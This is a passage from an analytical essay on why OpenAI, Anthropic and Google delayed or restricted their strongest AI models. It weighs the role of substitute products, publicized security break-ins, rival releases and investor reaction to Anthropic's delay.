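| GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | GPT-6 Astra |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | All its current models |

Having another competitive model to offer probably matters more than anything else here, because a company that holds back a dangerous model then loses growth rather than existing revenue. All of these companies had such a substitute, so their decisions are limited evidence of what a developer without one would do. A developer whose current product was falling badly behind might decide differently.

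Public incidents also helped. A source told Axios that the July break-in had started a broader change in how the companies thought about safety, and a pause is much easier to defend to investors when the reason for it has just been in the news. Some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. But if Amodei's account of the November delay is right, a company could delay without a public incident. Incidents also weren't always enough, since Google's three break-ins stayed out of the news for four months.

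The influence of rivals is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some work in August, which must have made it easier for each to do so. But as OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of typical work by about a quarter, and Google released two new models. OpenAI kept its restrictions on Astra anyway. It may have helped that Anthropic and Google were also reserving their strongest cyber tools for selected customers, so customers who disliked the restrictions had few better alternatives.

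Investors reacted more calmly than executives tend to expect. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. The company had listed only eleven days earlier, and newly listed shares move for many reasons, so the rise isn't evidence that investors like caution. But it does make it harder to claim that shareholders would never accept a delay.

The company in the nine-day case shares the most important of these advantages, an older model to sell, but it doesn't have OpenAI's freedom over timing. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI was still declining to say when the model would be widely available, so it could delay wide release without missing an announced date.
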